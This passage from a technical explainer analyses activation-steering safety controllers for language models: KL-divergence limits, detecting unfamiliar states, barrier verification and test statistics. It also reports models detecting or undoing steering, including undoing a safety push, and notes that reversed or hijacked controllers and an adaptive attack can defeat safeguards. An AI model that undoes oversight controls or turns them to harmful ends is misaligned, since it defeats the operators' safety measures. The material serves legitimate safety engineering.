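A simple controller is less prone to this kind of error. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so it has no isolated peaks for the controller to reach. LiSeCo also stops adjusting the model's internal state once the score reaches its limit, whereas RE-Control keeps adjusting it for a set number of steps at every token, even if the answer is already good. But in the test with 14 merged barriers, replacing BarrierSteer's neural networks with simpler linear probes roughly tripled the share of harmful answers.

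### Limiting the change

Another safeguard is to limit how far the controller may move the model from its normal behaviour. The length of a push is a crude measure of this, because two pushes of equal length can have very different effects on the text. Entesari and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and unsteered token probabilities. For a small push, it is approximately half the variance of the changes in the token scores:

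KL ≈ ½ Var(change in token score)

The variance weights each token by its original probability. It is zero for a push that raises every token's score by 1, which is right because such a push leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The formula becomes inaccurate for larger pushes. Suppose a model picks token A with probability 99% and token B with 1%, and a push lowers A's score by 1 and raises B's by 1. B's probability rises to about 7%. The formula gives a divergence of 0.020, but the true figure is 0.077. A controller that relies on the formula could therefore exceed its limit by making rare tokens much more likely. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't guarantee accuracy for large pushes.

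A limit of ε on the true divergence over the whole answer would guarantee, by Pinsker's inequality, that steering changes the probability of any outcome by at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, a badly trained controller could raise the chance of a harmful answer by at most 10 percentage points, but no controller could lower it by more than that either.

The divergence needed to make a model safe depends on how often its answers would be harmful. If half of its answers to a prompt would be harmful, a controller that makes them all safe must produce a divergence of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If only one answer in a thousand would be harmful, a divergence of 0.001 can be enough. An operator would therefore want to limit divergence tightly on ordinary prompts and loosely on dangerous ones, which requires a reliable sensor to tell them apart.

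The limit also has to cover the entire answer. Divergences add up over tokens, so a limit of 0.02 on a 500-token answer allows an average of only 0.00004 per token. Poupart and colleagues used a similar rule to set the strength of their vector, and in the grid they got a divergence of 0.097 against a target of 0.1. But that target applied to a single action. At 0.1 per token, the total for a 500-token answer could reach 50, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything.

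### States that the controller creates

RE-Control's value function estimates how an answer will turn out without steering. But once the controller starts steering, each push can change the next token, and the resulting text may be unlike anything in the training data.

RE-Control reduces this problem by editing only the last layer's output, just before the model computes the token scores. The edit doesn't enter the key-value cache, so the model processes the rest of the conversation as if it had chosen the same tokens without steering. A controller at an earlier layer changes the cache, and its sensor then has to score states that, as Mishra and colleagues proved, almost surely no prompt would produce.

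MISVO estimates how a push affects the text from answers that the unsteered model wrote, which introduces error. Entesari and colleagues prove a bound on this error at a given token. The bound grows with the total length of the pushes at all earlier tokens, so small pushes can add up. If every push has the same length, the bound is about five times as large at token 500 as at token 100. The actual error may be much smaller, but a controller that works on short answers still needs separate tests on long ones.

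The most direct remedy is to collect data while the controller is running. The operator lets the steered model write answers, labels them, retrains the controller and repeats the process. MISVO similarly samples new answers from the steered model after each update. Kong and colleagues trained their value function only on data from the unsteered model, and suggest further rounds as future work. But retraining the controller also changes which states occur, so the operator can't assume that the process will converge, and has to test the final controller on answers the model writes while that controller is running.

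An alarm for unfamiliar states, one of the triggers in the Simplex design, can catch some of the remaining cases. The operator can base it on the average hidden state and how much states normally vary in each direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give a formula for how easily an ideal linear detector could find a push of strength α along a vector v:

signal = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

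Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how states normally vary. A push of length 2 is easy to detect along a direction in which states have a standard deviation of 0.5, because it moves the state by four standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 4, the same push is harder to detect because it moves the state by only half a standard deviation.

If the operator calibrates the alarm only on an unsteered model, the controller's own steering may set it off, so the calibration data should come from a steered model too. A harmless question in a rare language can also set off the alarm.

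### When the model detects or undoes the push

Language models sometimes recognise a controller's inputs as interference, which control theory normally assumes a system doesn't do. Lindsey (2025) found that Claude models can sometimes report that someone has added a concept's vector to their hidden states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds on this finding with experiments in which the prompt explained that this might happen and asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". At a moderate injection strength, Gemma3-27B correctly reported 10.8% of injections and never reported one that hadn't occurred.

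The ability seems to come from post-training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has released versions from each training stage, it first appeared after DPO. Current models may also be more capable of this than they normally show. When the researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction, its detection rate rose to 63.8%, and it falsely reported an injection in 7.3% of the cases without one.

These figures come from a prompt that asks the model to look for an intervention. Gemma detected fewer injections and gave more false reports when the prompt only asked whether it noticed anything unusual, and chatbot users don't normally ask even that. The intervention may still leave traces. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect an earlier injection even when no steering is active while they answer.

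A model that can detect steering isn't necessarily better at resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to report injected vectors, then steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions. Each cell gives the rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Injections detected | Steering produced the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
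| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after fine-tuning, partly because they stayed fluent under strong steering. The original models often wrote nonsense instead, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer. The fine-tuning also weakened safety training. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%.

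Some models recover from steering without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked to explain everyday subjects while being steered towards an unrelated one. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better explanation. It recovered this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it went off topic, the rate rose to 14.8%.

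Much of this recovery seems to be a response to the off-topic text rather than to the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer with an off-topic beginning, it restarted more often than the steered model did. However, the text alone didn't fully explain why the steered model stayed on topic after restarting. The researchers also identified 26 internal features associated with the restarts, and switching these off reduced recoveries by about a quarter.

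A model may also undo a beneficial push from a safety layer. A feedback controller would measure the recovery as a new error and push harder, which could damage the text. The measured recovery rates are low, and a push towards refusal may not produce the obviously irrelevant text that leads to a restart. But the only large model in this test dates from 2024, and newer models may recover more often. An operator can measure this by counting restarts with the controller on and off. The comparison should include a system prompt that tells the model to correct itself, since such a prompt could work against the controller.

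### Later training and harmful targets

If a developer keeps training a model with the controller in place, the model can learn to depend on the controller or to produce hidden states that satisfy the controller's sensor without behaving more safely.

The controller can also make a model less safe. Nguyen and colleagues used PID steering both to reduce toxicity and to make models answer harmful requests. An attacker could reverse RE-Control's effect by subtracting the gradient instead of adding it. Kong and colleagues warn against training its value function on harmful goals.

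This adds little risk for a model with public weights, because its users can already edit the hidden states. It adds more risk on a company's servers, where someone who gains access to the controller's settings could make the model less safe without changing the weights. The company should protect those settings as carefully as the weights, and test the model on a set of harmful requests whenever the settings change.

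### Checking a learned barrier

To prove that a learned barrier b works, an engineer has to show that for every state with b ≥ 0, some permitted push leads to a next state that also has b ≥ 0. Testing a sample of states isn't enough, because a violation may occur at a state between the ones tested.

One method is to check the barrier value after the best push at a grid of states, then use a limit on how fast that value can change to cover the states in between. Suppose the grid points are 0.1 apart along a line and the value changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Every state on the line is within 0.05 of a grid point, so its value is at most 0.25 lower than the value at that point. If the value is at least 0.25 at every grid point, it is non-negative everywhere on the line.

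A grid of states works well for a trolley with a position and a velocity, where 100 values of each give 10,000 points. Even with only two values per number, a hidden state with 4,096 numbers would need 2^4096 points, which is a number with more than 1,200 digits.

A solver can avoid the grid by searching for a state that violates the condition. It either finds one or proves that none exists. If it finds one, the engineer adds it to the training data and retrains the barrier. Such solvers work best on networks whose units compute max(0, z), because each unit is either on or off and the network is linear for each combination of on and off units. A network with 100 such units has 2^100 possible combinations. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but large networks are still hard to check.

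Interval arithmetic is faster. It calculates the range of values each unit can take, one layer at a time, but does not account for how the values are related. If x is between −1 and 1, it gives a range of −2 to 2 for x − x, which is always 0. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

The barrier network is also the smaller part of the problem, because the proof has to cover how the language model gets from one state to the next, which depends on billions of weights, the cache and the random choice of token. BarrierSteer's assumption that h' = u makes a proof much easier only because it leaves all of this out.

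A designer could make the barrier depend on only three projections of the hidden state. A grid with 100 values per projection would have a million points, which a computer can check easily. The designer would have to treat the rest of the model as a disturbance and estimate its largest possible effect from data. The proof would depend on that estimate, so it would be weaker than a full proof but much more informative than a proof for h' = u.

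The conditions that trigger a Simplex fallback need no such proof, because the software can check them directly at each push.

### What a test without failures proves

For the text itself, the available evidence is statistical. If p is the failure rate, n independent trials produce no failure with probability (1 − p)^n, as in the sampling method of Cheng and colleagues. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

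p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an operator who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Trials are often less independent than they look. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, which would put the rate below 0.04% if the answers were independent. But they came from only 38 prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how often restarts occur on other subjects.

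The rule also fails if the operator uses the same test to choose the controller. Suppose 20 versions of the controller all have a true failure rate of 0.3%. In a test with 1,000 trials, each has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so on average one version will show none by luck. The operator needs to test the chosen version on a new set of prompts.

Above all, the bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. BarrierSteer stopped every known attack tried on Gemma-2-9B. If those attempts counted as 720 independent trials (nine attacks on 80 behaviours), the rule of three would put the success rate of known attacks below about 0.4%. But in the same tests by Tran and colleagues, the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time.
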